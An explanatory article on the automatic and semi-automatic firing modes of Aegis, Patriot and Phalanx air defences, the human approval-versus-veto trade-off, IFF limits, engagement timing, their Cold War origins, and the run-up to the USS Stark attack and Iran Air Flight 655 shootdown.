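# Automatic firing modes in missile defence and their record of mistaken shootdowns

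## Why air defences have an automatic firing mode

An air defence system combines radars, computers and weapons to shoot down aircraft and missiles that approach a ship or a place on land. Most of the public record concerns three American systems: Aegis, which runs the defences of U.S. Navy cruisers and destroyers; Patriot, a truck-mounted missile battery of the U.S. Army; and Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that ships carry for close-in defence. Crews can set all three to automatic mode, in which the system fires at targets that meet preset criteria unless a human stops it. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a shot but cannot fire until a human approves it.

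Automatic modes exist because an attack can leave operators no time to approve each shot. Work (2021), a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, describes these modes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* as a way to cope with air or missile raids that would overwhelm human operators. In such a raid, called a saturation attack, more weapons arrive together than operators can handle one by one. *FM 3-01* (2020), the U.S. Army's field manual for air defence units, includes massed fire among the traditional tactics that enemies will continue to use.

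Automatic mode is risky because friendly aircraft and airliners also fly in the airspace that air defences cover. If one is misidentified, the system can fire on it without anyone approving the launch.

### From detection to launch

The armed services use different terms for the steps of an engagement, but the steps are much the same everywhere. A radar first detects something. The computer then links successive detections into a track, the system's running record of one object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. From then on, the crew and computer work only from the track. If it is wrong, because the radar has picked up interference or the computer has confused two objects, everything they base on it is wrong too.

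The next two judgements, classification and identification, are easy to confuse. Classification determines what kind of object the track is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. (The U.S. Army's definition is wider and includes nationality.) Identification determines whose side it is on. A crew can correctly classify a track as a fighter and still not know whose fighter it is. Misclassifying a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile is more dangerous. The Army generally treats ballistic missiles as hostile and advises commanders to base their rules for them on the shape of the trajectory, so the question of whose side the aircraft is on may hardly come up.

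The computer also estimates where the object is heading and when it will arrive, and assigns a weapon to it. The crew or the system then decides whether to shoot. Rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders on when crews may use force and who may authorise it, govern that decision. After the shot, the crew or the system assesses whether it worked and decides whether to fire again.

On an Aegis ship, the whole sequence can take seconds. Watermolen (2025), describing it for the Navy in *The shield of the fleet*, writes that the computers merge data from several sensors into one track, operators select a weapon, and the system calculates the timing and point of interception. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study that the U.S. Congress commissioned after the 1991 Gulf War, found that attacks on friendly forces usually came at the end of a chain of mistakes,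 and that correct information at any one link could have broken the chain. Aegis is designed for speed, but when the steps follow one another within seconds, people have fewer chances to supply that information.

### Approval and veto

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes where people act in the engagement process. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on Patriot, off and on, for more than 35 years. While the radar detects and classifies tracks, operators add what they know from outside the system and apply the rules of engagement to judge whether a track is hostile. The two modes are the same until the decision to fire. If the operator does nothing at that point, the system fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. In either mode, the operator can still abort the missile in flight if somebody notices in time.

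Specialists say the human is "in the loop" in semi-automatic mode and "on the loop" in automatic mode. In automatic mode, the human's job is to watch and to intervene when something is wrong, which is called supervisory control.

An operator with a veto sits at the same console and has the same power to prevent a shot as one who must approve it. But if the operator is late, distracted or unsure, a system under veto fires, while one that needs approval holds fire and leaves the ship or base exposed. A veto also takes as much understanding as an approval, because the operator has to notice the track, reach a different conclusion from the computer's, and act before the interceptor arrives. Hawley doubts that people can do this dependably. They are poor at staying vigilant through long uneventful stretches and at keeping track of the wider situation, which they must understand to intervene soundly.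 His evidence comes mainly from one army's use of Patriot, though the weakness he describes is a general human one.

Crews exercise the veto through specific orders. The strongest, "hold fire", stops a system from firing in any mode, and the U.S. Army also requires units to stop missiles already in flight if the equipment allows it. "Cease fire" ends the firing sequence but lets missiles in flight continue. "Engage hold" makes sense only in automatic mode. It blocks automatic fire at one chosen target but lets the system fire at the others, and it applies only to Patriot and to THAAD, an Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot.

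The choice between approval and veto comes up a second time in the chain of command above the console. Under what the Army calls centralised control, a higher headquarters must authorise each engagement. Under decentralised control the headquarters watches and steps in by exception. This choice is separate from the mode of the weapon. A battery can run in semi-automatic mode under decentralised control, so that an operator approves the shot while headquarters merely has the chance to object. Knowing the mode of the weapon, then, does not settle who agreed to the shot. (The Army's phrase "autonomous operations" has nothing to do with computers, incidentally. It means that a unit has lost contact with its headquarters and its commander decides alone.)

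Lack of time moves firing decisions down this chain even where no automatic mode is involved. The Army delegates authority to fire on small drones and incoming rockets to the lowest level the rules permit, because there is no time to wait for a higher command to decide.

### What a silent transponder proves

The main electronic aid to identification is IFF (identification friend or foe). A coded radio signal prompts a friendly aircraft's transponder, a small automatic radio, to reply. The equipment that sends the signal usually points the same way as the radar, so the operator can match the reply to a particular track. Military versions encrypt both the signal and the reply to keep an enemy from posing as a friend or tricking friendly aircraft into revealing themselves.

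Despite its name, IFF identifies only friends. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't reply remains unidentified. Its transponder may have failed or may hold the wrong code, or it may belong to a neutral country that never had the codes. The pilot may also have switched the transponder off. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done so over enemy territory in the Vietnam War because they feared a reply would reveal their position.

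Airliners carry transponders that share one mode with military transponders, according to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of the same congressional study. In that mode, an airliner sends the number air traffic controllers use to identify the flight. Airliners have no encrypted mode, so a warship that sends one an encrypted query will get no reply. The lack of a reply shows only that the aircraft is not a friendly military aircraft with a working transponder.

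There is some disagreement about how much weight a crew should give to an aircraft's failure to reply with a friendly code. The U.S. Army lists the lack of a proper friendly code as an example of grounds on which a commander may declare an aircraft hostile. The Office of Technology Assessment expected most shooters to hesitate before firing on that ground alone. The right answer depends on what else is flying, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Where a crew's own side controls the air, almost any unidentified aircraft is likely to be friendly, and one that doesn't reply is probably a friendly aircraft with a fault.

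Military planners have long known that identification friend or foe (IFF) systems can fail. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a set of procedures for the four U.S. services, names encrypted IFF as the primary means of identifying friendly aircraft and ships, but also tells commanders how to manage when it does not work normally. The problem persists with newer equipment. The Indian research centre CAPSS (2026) describes a case in which a U.S. warship fired on returning American jets although everyone involved had the current generation of IFF and a shared data link.

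A mistaken engagement is firing on an aircraft that is not an enemy. Fratricide is a mistaken engagement in which the victim belongs to one's own or an allied force, so shooting down a foreign airliner is a mistaken engagement but not fratricide. Official usage is looser. The Office of Technology Assessment found no universally accepted definition of fratricide, and the U.S. Army applies the term to neutral aircraft in at least one passage. Some work separates attacks on friendly and allied units from unintended attacks on noncombatants.

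### How many seconds a crew has

A worked example with round, assumed numbers shows how tight the timing can be. Put a ship's radar 20 m above the water and let an anti-ship missile fly towards it at a height of 5 m. Radar waves travel nearly straight while the sea curves away beneath them, so the missile stays hidden until it clears the horizon. The usual approximation for that distance, in kilometres, with both heights in metres, is

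d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where the constant allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the air. Here d = 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km.

Suppose the ship must destroy the missile 10 km away, which leaves some room for another attempt, and its interceptor averages 800 m/s. The interceptor needs 12.5 seconds to fly 10 km, so the crew must launch it 12.5 seconds before the missile reaches that distance.

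| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fly from 27.6 km to 10 km | 59 s | 18 s |
| Flight time of the interceptor | 12.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Time left before launch | about 46 s | about 5 s |

Tracking, classification, identification and the decision to fire must all happen within the time shown in the bottom row. If human approval takes 10 seconds, the crew has time to look, consult someone and look again when facing the slower missile, but a single approval takes twice the time available against the faster one.

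Suppose eight of the slower missiles clear the horizon together. An operator who approves shots one after another needs 80 seconds for all eight, and has approved four when the 46 seconds run out. The eighth interceptor launches at 80 seconds and meets its missile about 2.6 km from the ship, leaving hardly any time to try again. If all eight missiles fly at 1,000 m/s, they reach the ship in under 28 seconds, by which time the operator has approved two shots.

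These figures overstate the time available to the defence, because they assume that the radar sees the missile as soon as it clears the horizon and that building a track takes no time. They also leave out ways to save time. Two operators could divide the work, or one could approve the whole group with a single command, so a saturation attack does not strictly force a crew into automatic mode. But an operator who approves eight tracks after examining one or two has not judged the others, so approval loses most of its value as a safeguard.

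Ballistic missiles pose the same difficulty because they are very fast, even though they approach from high above the horizon. Tactical ballistic missiles are short-range weapons, such as the Scud, that follow a high arc to their targets. Hawley judges that engagements with them are too complex and too short for a human to take part in directly.

A crew often has minutes to respond to an airliner, compared with seconds for a low missile. For an airliner at 10,000 m, the same formula gives a horizon of about 430 km, and at 250 m/s the airliner would take 28 minutes to come within 10 km of the ship. No crew gets all of that time, since its radar may not reach that far and it may not notice the track at once. If the system or the crew mistakes the aircraft for a missile, the crew loses the extra time, because everyone acts as quickly as a missile would require.

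### Two ways to be wrong

An air defence can fail by letting a missile through or by shooting down the wrong aircraft. Unless its information improves, almost any rule that makes one of these errors rarer makes the other more common. Requiring approval before firing protects aircraft, but the shot may come too late. Automatic mode avoids that delay but increases the risk that nobody catches a misidentified track.

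Whether it is worse to shoot down a friendly aircraft or to let an attacker through depends on what is being defended and whether there are further defences behind the first. The Office of Technology Assessment compared an aircraft carrier with a wide area of territory defended in several layers. One attacker that gets through to a carrier can disable a ship with thousands of people and dozens of aircraft aboard, so in wartime the Navy assumed that an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it could show otherwise. Over the territory, an intruder that gets past one layer still has to face the next, so defenders could treat an unknown aircraft as possibly friendly until they had positive evidence that it was hostile.

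Commanders can change the identification required before firing without changing the firing mode. Under the order "weapons tight", which the U.S. Army calls the normal status, units may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. An automatic system with strict firing criteria may therefore endanger fewer aircraft than a semi-automatic one whose crew has orders to treat every unidentified aircraft as an enemy.

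Too much caution can also increase deaths. The Office of Technology Assessment drew total losses as a U-shaped curve. As safeguards tighten, deaths from friendly fire fall, but past some point deaths from enemy fire rise faster than friendly-fire deaths fall. The curve is a sketch with no data behind it, so it cannot show how strict the safeguards should be. The same study offers some evidence that pressure impairs judgement. In air defence training, the crews of the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors. These crews cannot engage a jet until it is almost overhead, when the choice feels like "us or them".

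Drones have brought the same trade-off back. JIATF 401, a U.S. counter-drone task force, anticipates in a recent handbook that autonomous systems will have more latitude in contested combat than in protecting the homeland, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*. This is presumably because a missed drone is the more likely disaster over a battlefield, while the air over an American city contains much more that nobody should shoot at.

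## How Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot were built to fire automatically, 1969–1987

The automatic modes of Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx date from the Cold War, when American planners expected saturation attacks by Soviet missiles and aircraft. At sea, the targets would be aircraft carriers. In *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a 2021 interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the Missile Defense Agency's Aegis programme, described the threat as Soviet warships and Backfire bombers firing large numbers of anti-ship cruise missiles. Failed live firings in the 1960s had helped persuade the Navy that its missiles could not stop such a raid. According to Watermolen, the three types, Talos, Terrier and Tartar, were largely disconnected from one another because the Navy had developed them independently.

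The U.S. Army expected to fight its hardest air battle in Europe. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, it began work on the Patriot concept in 1961 to replace the older Hawk and Nike Hercules missiles, and at first it wanted a weapon against aircraft only. A full battalion had 192 missiles ready to fire, with six batteries of eight launchers and four missiles on each launcher. By 1997, when the Army published the field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, it no longer expected a massive Soviet-style air operation, but Patriot still had its automatic mode from the Cold War.

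### Earlier systems: SAGE and Safeguard

Computers had been taking over parts of air defence since the 1950s. The change has been traced to the Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic bombers. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, directed the air defence of the continental United States from the late 1950s. Its computers combined reports from radars around the edge of the country into tracks and showed operators which defences were within range. The operators then gave the orders. In 1956 the Navy began a smaller version for groups of ships, the Naval Tactical Data System.

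SAGE and its naval counterpart mainly automated the handling of information. Safeguard, which the United States operated briefly in the 1970s to defend against long-range ballistic missiles, automated much more. Hawley describes it as nearly autonomous because the computer ran the battle once people authorized it to start engaging. This design was reasonable for a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there are no airliners and almost anything on a missile's path is a warhead. Patriot's designers later reused Safeguard's firing logic at much lower altitudes, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use.

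### Aegis: four settings and a key

In 1969 the Navy renamed its Advanced Surface Missile System project Aegis. Wayne Meyer, the officer who led it, listed a short reaction time among its main requirements in a January 1973 briefing. Druggan links the system's automation to that requirement, since any delay between the radar and the launcher could be fatal. The test ship USS Norton Sound received the first development model of the radar in 1973, and the first Aegis cruiser, USS Ticonderoga, entered service in 1983. According to the U.S. Navy's official fact file, *AEGIS Weapon System*, the radar can track more than 100 targets at once. About ten or twelve people stand watch.

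*Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) gives the fullest public account of how a crew switches Aegis to automatic fire. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who had worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, watched sailors demonstrate the system at the Navy's training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia. Aegis has four settings for engaging a track.

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
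| Manual | Displays the track | Works out the shot step by step and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the shot | Completes it and decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Works out more of the shot | Must still act before anything fires |
| Auto-Special | Selects the target and fires | Watches, and can stop the engagement |

Only Auto-Special is an automatic mode. Auto SM is semi-automatic despite its name, so a report that a ship was "in auto" does not prove that it fired by itself.

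Scharre is definite that a human must act in Auto SM, but Druggan told CSIS that the plain "auto" setting can in some cases also fire without a person pressing the button, and that the crew decides separately whether to keep a person in the loop at the end. Druggan had commanded an Aegis destroyer, but he was giving a quick summary in conversation, so the difference may be one of wording. It may also be one of software version, since several were in service at once. The two men agree about Auto-Special, the setting that matters most here.

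A captain can apply different settings to different kinds of targets at the same time. The crew activates doctrine statements, which are if-then rules for identifying or engaging tracks, and each engagement rule has its own setting. One rule might put aircraft under Auto SM while another puts cruise missiles, which give less warning, under Auto-Special.

Officers and senior sailors draft these rules months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. The rules depend on the mission and the intelligence on the region, so a destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different rules from one bound for the western Pacific. Some are for ordinary conditions, when there is time to examine each track, and others are for a saturation attack. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre when Scharre visited, described testing how the rules for a saturation attack overlap, then grouping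 them so that one button activates them all.

Only the captain may activate these rules. The captain can delegate that authority in advance, in written orders, to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship in combat during a watch. Galluch was comfortable sailing for months in the Gulf with none of the rules active, as long as they were tested and ready. In his view, manual control works well against one or two missiles but breaks down when the same dozen people are also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting small boats while cruise missiles come in from several directions.

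Aegis also has a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch. With the key removed or turned to red, no voltage can reach the weapons, so nothing can launch, whatever rules are active. Turning the key to green makes the weapons live. When a ship arrives in a new region, the crew activates its rules with the weapons locked and watches whether any local traffic would trigger a launch.

At Dahlgren, the sailors fired one simulated shot in each setting. In manual, they launched well under a minute after seeing the target. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half. In Auto-Special, Scharre reported, the system launched only a few seconds after the key was turned. In a last run, the crew let the system fire, then pressed a button to destroy its missile in flight.

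In these Auto-Special runs, the key stayed on red until the target was on the screen. The officer who turned it to green therefore knew what the system would fire at and was in effect approving the shot. The demonstration involved one target at a time. In a saturation attack, a crew would presumably have to leave the key on green and could then only veto shots. How much control the crew has in practice depends on when it turns the key as well as on the setting.

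Scharre does not consider even this equivalent to a weapon that seeks out targets on its own. In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, a U.S. Army interview, he said the true equivalent would be to set a ship to Auto-Special, point it at enemy territory and have everyone get off.

### An invented doctrine statement and three tracks

Real doctrine statements are secret, so the one below is invented only to show how such a rule works. Its round numbers are not based on any real setting.

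> IF a track is within 30 km of the ship
> AND it is moving faster than 200 m/s
> AND its course will take it within 2 km of the ship
> AND it is not identified as friendly
> THEN engage it in Auto-Special.

Suppose the captain activates this rule, with the key on green, while three tracks are in range. The first is an anti-ship missile. The second is an airliner whose route passes well to one side of the ship. The third is a friendly fighter with a broken transponder, returning to a carrier just beyond the ship.

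| | Missile | Airliner | Friendly fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 25 km | 25 km | 21 km |
| Speed | 300 m/s | 230 m/s | 250 m/s |
| Closest approach to ship | 0.5 km | 9 km | 1 km |
| Identified as friendly? | No | No | No |
| Conditions met | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Result | System fires | No shot | System fires |

The system is correctly following the crew's rule when it fires on the fighter. The error is in the track, which is missing the one fact that would have saved the pilot. If the interceptor flies at 800 m/s towards a jet 21 km away that is approaching almost head-on at 250 m/s, the gap closes at 1,050 m/s, which leaves 20 seconds to abort the missile before they meet.

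The airliner is safe only because of its route. If the airway ran directly over the ship, the airliner would also meet all four conditions. A crew that tested the rule beforehand with the key on red would probably discover this from the regular traffic overhead, and could add a fifth condition, such as a maximum height. But the older Soviet bombers' missiles dived from high altitude, so a rule with a low ceiling would not have covered them for most of their flight. The captain could cover high tracks with a second rule in Semi-Auto, which would restore human approval before firing on the airliner but also the delay in firing on a diving missile.

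None of these changes protects the fighter, because it meets every criterion for a threat in the rule. Protecting it requires either adding its identity to the track another way, such as from a radio call or the carrier's record of its aircraft, or keeping Auto-Special off while friendly jets are landing.

It is easy to predict what a system will do when it follows a single rule, and harder when several rules overlap. *Next Generation Combat Systems* (2005) came from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which helps the Navy engineer Aegis. It lists knowing what the automation would do without human intervention among the things crews already found difficult, and expects the problem to grow. Schmid, Zitzman and colleagues had no reason to exaggerate this drawback, because they wanted future ships to have a much larger set of rules linking observable events to actions.

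### Patriot: the queue, the switches and the limits

A Patriot crew works in the engagement control station, a truck-mounted cabin that is the only part of the battery with people in it during an air battle. The U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) gives the most detailed public description of what happens there. Two people sit at radar consoles. One starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft. A third handles communications.

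Once each track has been identified, the computer works out which ones the battery may fire at, estimates the threat each poses to the places the battery is defending, and puts the most threatening in a "to-be-engaged queue", which it re-sorts every second. In semi-automatic mode, an operator works down the queue and presses a button to engage each target. In automatic mode, the computer engages the targets itself, and if it cannot yet fire at the first, it may move on to the next. Operators can still choose targets themselves in this mode.

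For each target in the queue, the console shows how many seconds the operator has to object before the system fires. The 1987 console made supervision harder because the computer re-sorted the queue every second, but the order on the screen didn't change until the operator pressed a button to update it. A blinking track number indicated that the list was out of date.

Whether automatic mode can fire at a track also depends on the weapons control status, an order of "hold", "tight" or "free" that limits what units may shoot at. On Patriot, these are also switch settings. The table shows when the computer may fire by itself.

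| Identity of the track | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | No | No | No |
| Unknown | No | No | Yes |
| Hostile | No | Yes | Yes |

If nobody selects a status, the system uses "weapons tight". Commanders can set different statuses for different blocks of airspace, for example "hold" around an area where friendly aircraft refuel. Under "hold", an operator can still fire by hand at a hostile track, but can fire at a track marked as a friend only after changing its identity. The protection these settings offer depends entirely on tracks being identified correctly.

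In 1987 Patriot had a separate automatic mode for identification, and the U.S. Army preferred crews to use it, even when a higher headquarters had the final say on identity. The Army reasoned that, with the right criteria, the computer identified tracks faster and more consistently than people and left operators free to examine unusual cases. The computer gave each track points using criteria the unit had loaded in advance. Crews could choose among three sets of points, for peacetime, rising tension and war, but could not change the values in a set.

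If both identification and engagement were automatic under "weapons tight", a track could go from first detection to launch without anyone touching a control. If only identification was automatic, an operator still had to approve the shot, but the computer alone might have judged the target hostile. A record of human approval therefore does not show that a person identified the aircraft.

The battalion headquarters had similar consoles and could also engage targets through its batteries. It could do so automatically only if the battery was in automatic mode and under centralised control. Headquarters could also use the data link to change a battery's weapons control status, one of the settings that determined what the battery would shoot at. The battery's computer accepted the change without anyone there having to confirm it.

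A crew can also hold back automatic fire at the launchers. Hawley explains that a battery can stay in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, and will then fire at nothing until a launcher returns to ready. This works much like the Aegis key, and carries the same condition. If a target is already waiting in the queue, the order to make the launchers ready is in effect an order to fire, and whoever gives it needs to know which mode the battery is in. (In 2003 an officer gave that order without meaning to fire, and a U.S. Navy pilot died.)

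In 1987 a crew could abort a single missile in flight, or destroy all of the battery's missiles in the air by switching off the radar's transmitter. Switching it off also erased every track, so a crew that did this to protect one aircraft would have stopped tracking all the others.

### A separate setting for ballistic missiles

The original Patriot could not engage ballistic missiles. Upgrades from 1988 onwards added a limited ability to do so and a separate automatic setting for them. A crew can now set the system to engage ballistic missiles automatically, because they arrive so fast, while leaving aircraft in semi-automatic mode. This keeps human approval where friendly pilots are most likely to be at risk, but an aircraft that the system misclassifies as a ballistic missile falls under the automatic setting too.

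*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Bertuccelli, 2004), gives rough timings for an engagement: 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, and the crew's step accounts for the whole range. The slides give flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven minutes for its Al Hussein.

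On those figures, a crew has time to approve a shot at one missile. If five Al Samouds arrived together and the crew spent 30 seconds checking each in turn, the checks would take 150 seconds and the other steps 40. The last interceptor would launch after 190 seconds, when its target might already have landed or have less than a minute left to fly. These timings are only a student's estimates, though he credits them to an Army air defence command. They suggest that individual approval becomes impractical for ballistic missiles too when several arrive at once.

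### The logic that Patriot inherited

Hawley's account of the origin of Patriot's automatic mode helps explain why he distrusted it. He worked on studies of the system from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. He thought the semi-automatic mode was a modest step beyond the older Hawk missile system, but the automatic mode was so different that he asked one of the manufacturer's engineers where it came from. The engineer said they had adapted the firing logic from Safeguard.

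Hawley had two objections to the transfer. First, the logic was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Safeguard would have met few of these at the edge of space, but Patriot would meet them constantly, among friendly aircraft and much other traffic. Second, the mode was mostly all-or-nothing. Once it was on, operators could let it run or stop it, but they could do little to influence the computer's decisions partway through an engagement.

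According to Scharre, an Aegis captain approves rules that the ship's own officers wrote for that deployment, so the automation carries out decisions the captain has already made. A Patriot crew, by contrast, chose from a handful of modes whose rules the designers had written years before, and might not fully understand the reasoning behind those rules.

The 1987 manual suggests that both men overstate the point a little. Crews and their battalions could define blocks of airspace, rank the places to defend and choose the weapons control status, all of which affected what the automatic mode would shoot at. But the two systems still differed in how far a crew could change the firing logic itself. A battery could restrict the automatic mode to certain tracks and areas, whereas an Aegis crew could write a new rule for a particular kind of threat and set the level of human control for that rule.

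According to Hawley, the Army first advised Patriot units not to use the automatic mode at all. Patriot had the mode because the logic was available from Safeguard and because it might be useful in some Cold War emergencies, when commanders would accept much higher risks. Opinion in the Army was divided even then. Some wanted automatic to be the preferred mode, while the early studies in which Hawley took part found it unsuitable against ordinary aircraft.

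The February 1987 manual seems inconsistent with the original guidance against automatic mode. It left operators to select either mode according to their unit's standing procedures, and it described automatic mode without warning against it. A prohibition may have appeared in the units' own procedures or in a classified document, or the Army may have relaxed its position between 1984 and 1987. The evidence for the original guidance is Hawley's recollection, published in 2017. He had taken part in the dispute, but he was also close to the decisions at the time. It seems safe to conclude that the Army had serious doubts about automatic mode when it fielded Patriot, but it is less clear how long units followed the guidance.

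### Phalanx: a gun with its own radars

Phalanx is a ship's last defence against missiles that get past its longer-range weapons. The U.S. Navy's interest in such a gun grew after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made missiles in 1967. The Navy tested a prototype at sea in 1973 and put the gun into service in 1980. Phalanx combines a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with a search radar and a tracking radar on a single mounting, so it can keep working if the ship's main combat system fails.

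Once the crew has armed Phalanx and selected automatic mode, its search radar sweeps the area around the ship. When the radar detects an object, the computer uses the object's speed and course to determine whether it is a threat. If it is, the tracking radar takes over, and the gun opens fire when the target comes within range. The tracking radar follows both the target and the bullets, and the computer corrects the aim to bring the two together. When the target breaks up or is no longer a threat, the gun stops firing and the search begins again.

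The Phalanx gun is effective out to about 1.5 km, and a missile at 300 m/s covers that distance in five seconds. The crew can set the gun to wait for an operator to press the firing button, but the operator then has to decide before the missile comes within range. The early version fired about 50 rounds a second from a magazine of roughly 1,000, so sailors had to reload after about 20 seconds of firing.

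Phalanx has no IFF equipment and classifies tracks by their movement, so friendly aircraft near the ship depend on the crew to keep the gun out of automatic mode or order it to hold fire. Its short range limits the danger. A circle with a radius of 1.5 km covers about 7 square kilometres, compared with more than 2,800 for the 30 km circle in the hypothetical Aegis rule. Few aircraft have reason to fly that close to a warship, except those operating from it or taking part in gunnery exercises.

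The gun has since gained other uses. Druggan told CSIS that it works against many anti-ship cruise missiles, though not all, and is also very useful against small boats. In 2005 the U.S. Army began using a trailer-mounted land version to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. Its rounds explode in the air if they miss, so that they do not fall on the people below. The mechanism is much the same as at sea, but helicopters and transport aircraft come and go over a base all day. Soldiers therefore controlled the gun from a command post that also tracked friendly aircraft, so that they could withhold fire when one was in the way.

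Goalkeeper, a Dutch naval gun system of the same generation, has a heavier 30 mm gun and can also detect and fire at targets without an operator. Iron Dome, which Israel first used in combat in 2011, fires interceptor missiles at rockets and shells. Its computer predicts where each one will land, and the system saves interceptors by not firing at those headed for open ground. Public descriptions differ on whether an operator must approve each launch.

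### What is public, and whether it still holds

The names of the Aegis and Patriot modes, the people who may select them and the ways to stop a launch are public, but the numerical settings that determine what the systems fire at are not public. The U.S. Army at first restricted its 1987 manual to government agencies and released it to the public in 1994. It kept the point values for identification and the data on Patriot's performance in a separate secret volume. The Navy let Scharre describe what he saw at Dahlgren but did not let him record the exact words of the crew's commands. Outsiders can therefore learn how a mode works in general, but they usually need an official investigation to learn which settings a crew was using on a given day.

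The best recent evidence that the systems still work this way is for Aegis. Druggan listed the same four settings in 2021, when about 90 American ships carried the system. He described the doctrine statements as fixed rules set in advance and said that the captain remains accountable for every weapon the ship fires. Engineers were by then using machine learning to improve some of the calculations for ballistic missile defence, but he wanted serving officers to have a say before machine learning played any part in the decision to fire.

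Lockheed Martin, which develops the Aegis software, put more weight on automation. In an interview from about the same time, The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, the company's Rich Calabrese said that Aegis could in theory always have operated fully autonomously, and that how autonomously it runs depends on how much its users trust it. He thought operators now have little time to be in the loop, so crews will rely increasingly on "command by negation", in which the system proceeds unless someone objects. Calabrese has a commercial interest in automation, and his remarks also covered choices such as which radar or interceptor to use, so they do not show that ships spend more time in Auto-Special. In Watermolen's 2025 account for the Navy, operators still select the weapon.

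Less information is available on the other two. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions, but does not describe their controls. The most recent detailed account of Patriot, Hawley's from January 2017, describes the same two modes, the separate setting for ballistic missiles and the ability to abort in flight. The consoles and software have changed considerably since 1987, so details such as the blinking track number may well be obsolete.

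## USS Stark and Iran Air Flight 655, 1987–1988

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship never fired back, and 37 sailors died. Less than fourteen months later, also in the Gulf, the cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Stark's failure to fire helped bring about the shootdown because it changed what the Navy expected of its captains. Vincennes had the Aegis system, but people approved the shot.

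### The attack on USS Stark

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and since 1984 each had attacked merchant ships in the Gulf to damage the other's trade. According to a chronology in the Los Angeles Times (1987), an American radar plane told Stark more than an hour before the attack that an aircraft, "assumed friendly" and probably Iraqi, was flying in its general direction. Stark tracked the jet from 70 nautical miles away. At 27 miles the crew noticed that it had switched on its radar, but judged that the pilot was searching rather than aiming. The pilot fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles 70 seconds apart. Both hit, and the second exploded in a crew compartment. The attack killed 37 people and wounded 21, according to Crane's *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (2019).

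A U.S. Naval Institute timeline covers the last minutes. At 21:07 an officer noticed that the jet had changed course. The crew called the captain, Glenn Brindel, but could not find him. At 21:08 Stark radioed the pilot to ask for identification, just as the second missile was leaving the jet. At about the same time the crew put the Phalanx gun in "standby mode", in which it does not fire by itself. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to the officer directing the ship's defence.

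The Phalanx gun had been out of automatic mode by choice. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Brindel explained that he normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. His concern was reasonable, since Phalanx has no IFF equipment. But keeping the gun in manual requires someone to recognise an attack in time to change the setting, and nobody on Stark did.

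Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* reported that experts thought the Phalanx gun was the only weapon on board that could stop a missile at close range. It also reported that unnamed Navy technicians said the gun needed a computer part when Stark left port the day before, though an official had no evidence of that.

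The Navy reprimanded Brindel and the ship's weapons officer, and both were leaving the service by the time the Los Angeles Times published *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. Other captains bound for the Gulf almost certainly knew what had happened to them.

### What captains were to do next time

The main source on both the new orders and the downing of the airliner is the U.S. military's own inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His superiors General George Crist, head of U.S. Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added written endorsements in which they sometimes disagree with him and with each other.

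Crowe wrote that after the attack on Stark, commanders received revised rules of engagement that "clarified" their authority to protect their ships without first being shot at. The word "clarified" implies that captains already had this authority, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Attack on Stark shows US military isn't 'trigger-happy'* reported at the time that Stark had orders to make sure it was under fire before shooting back.

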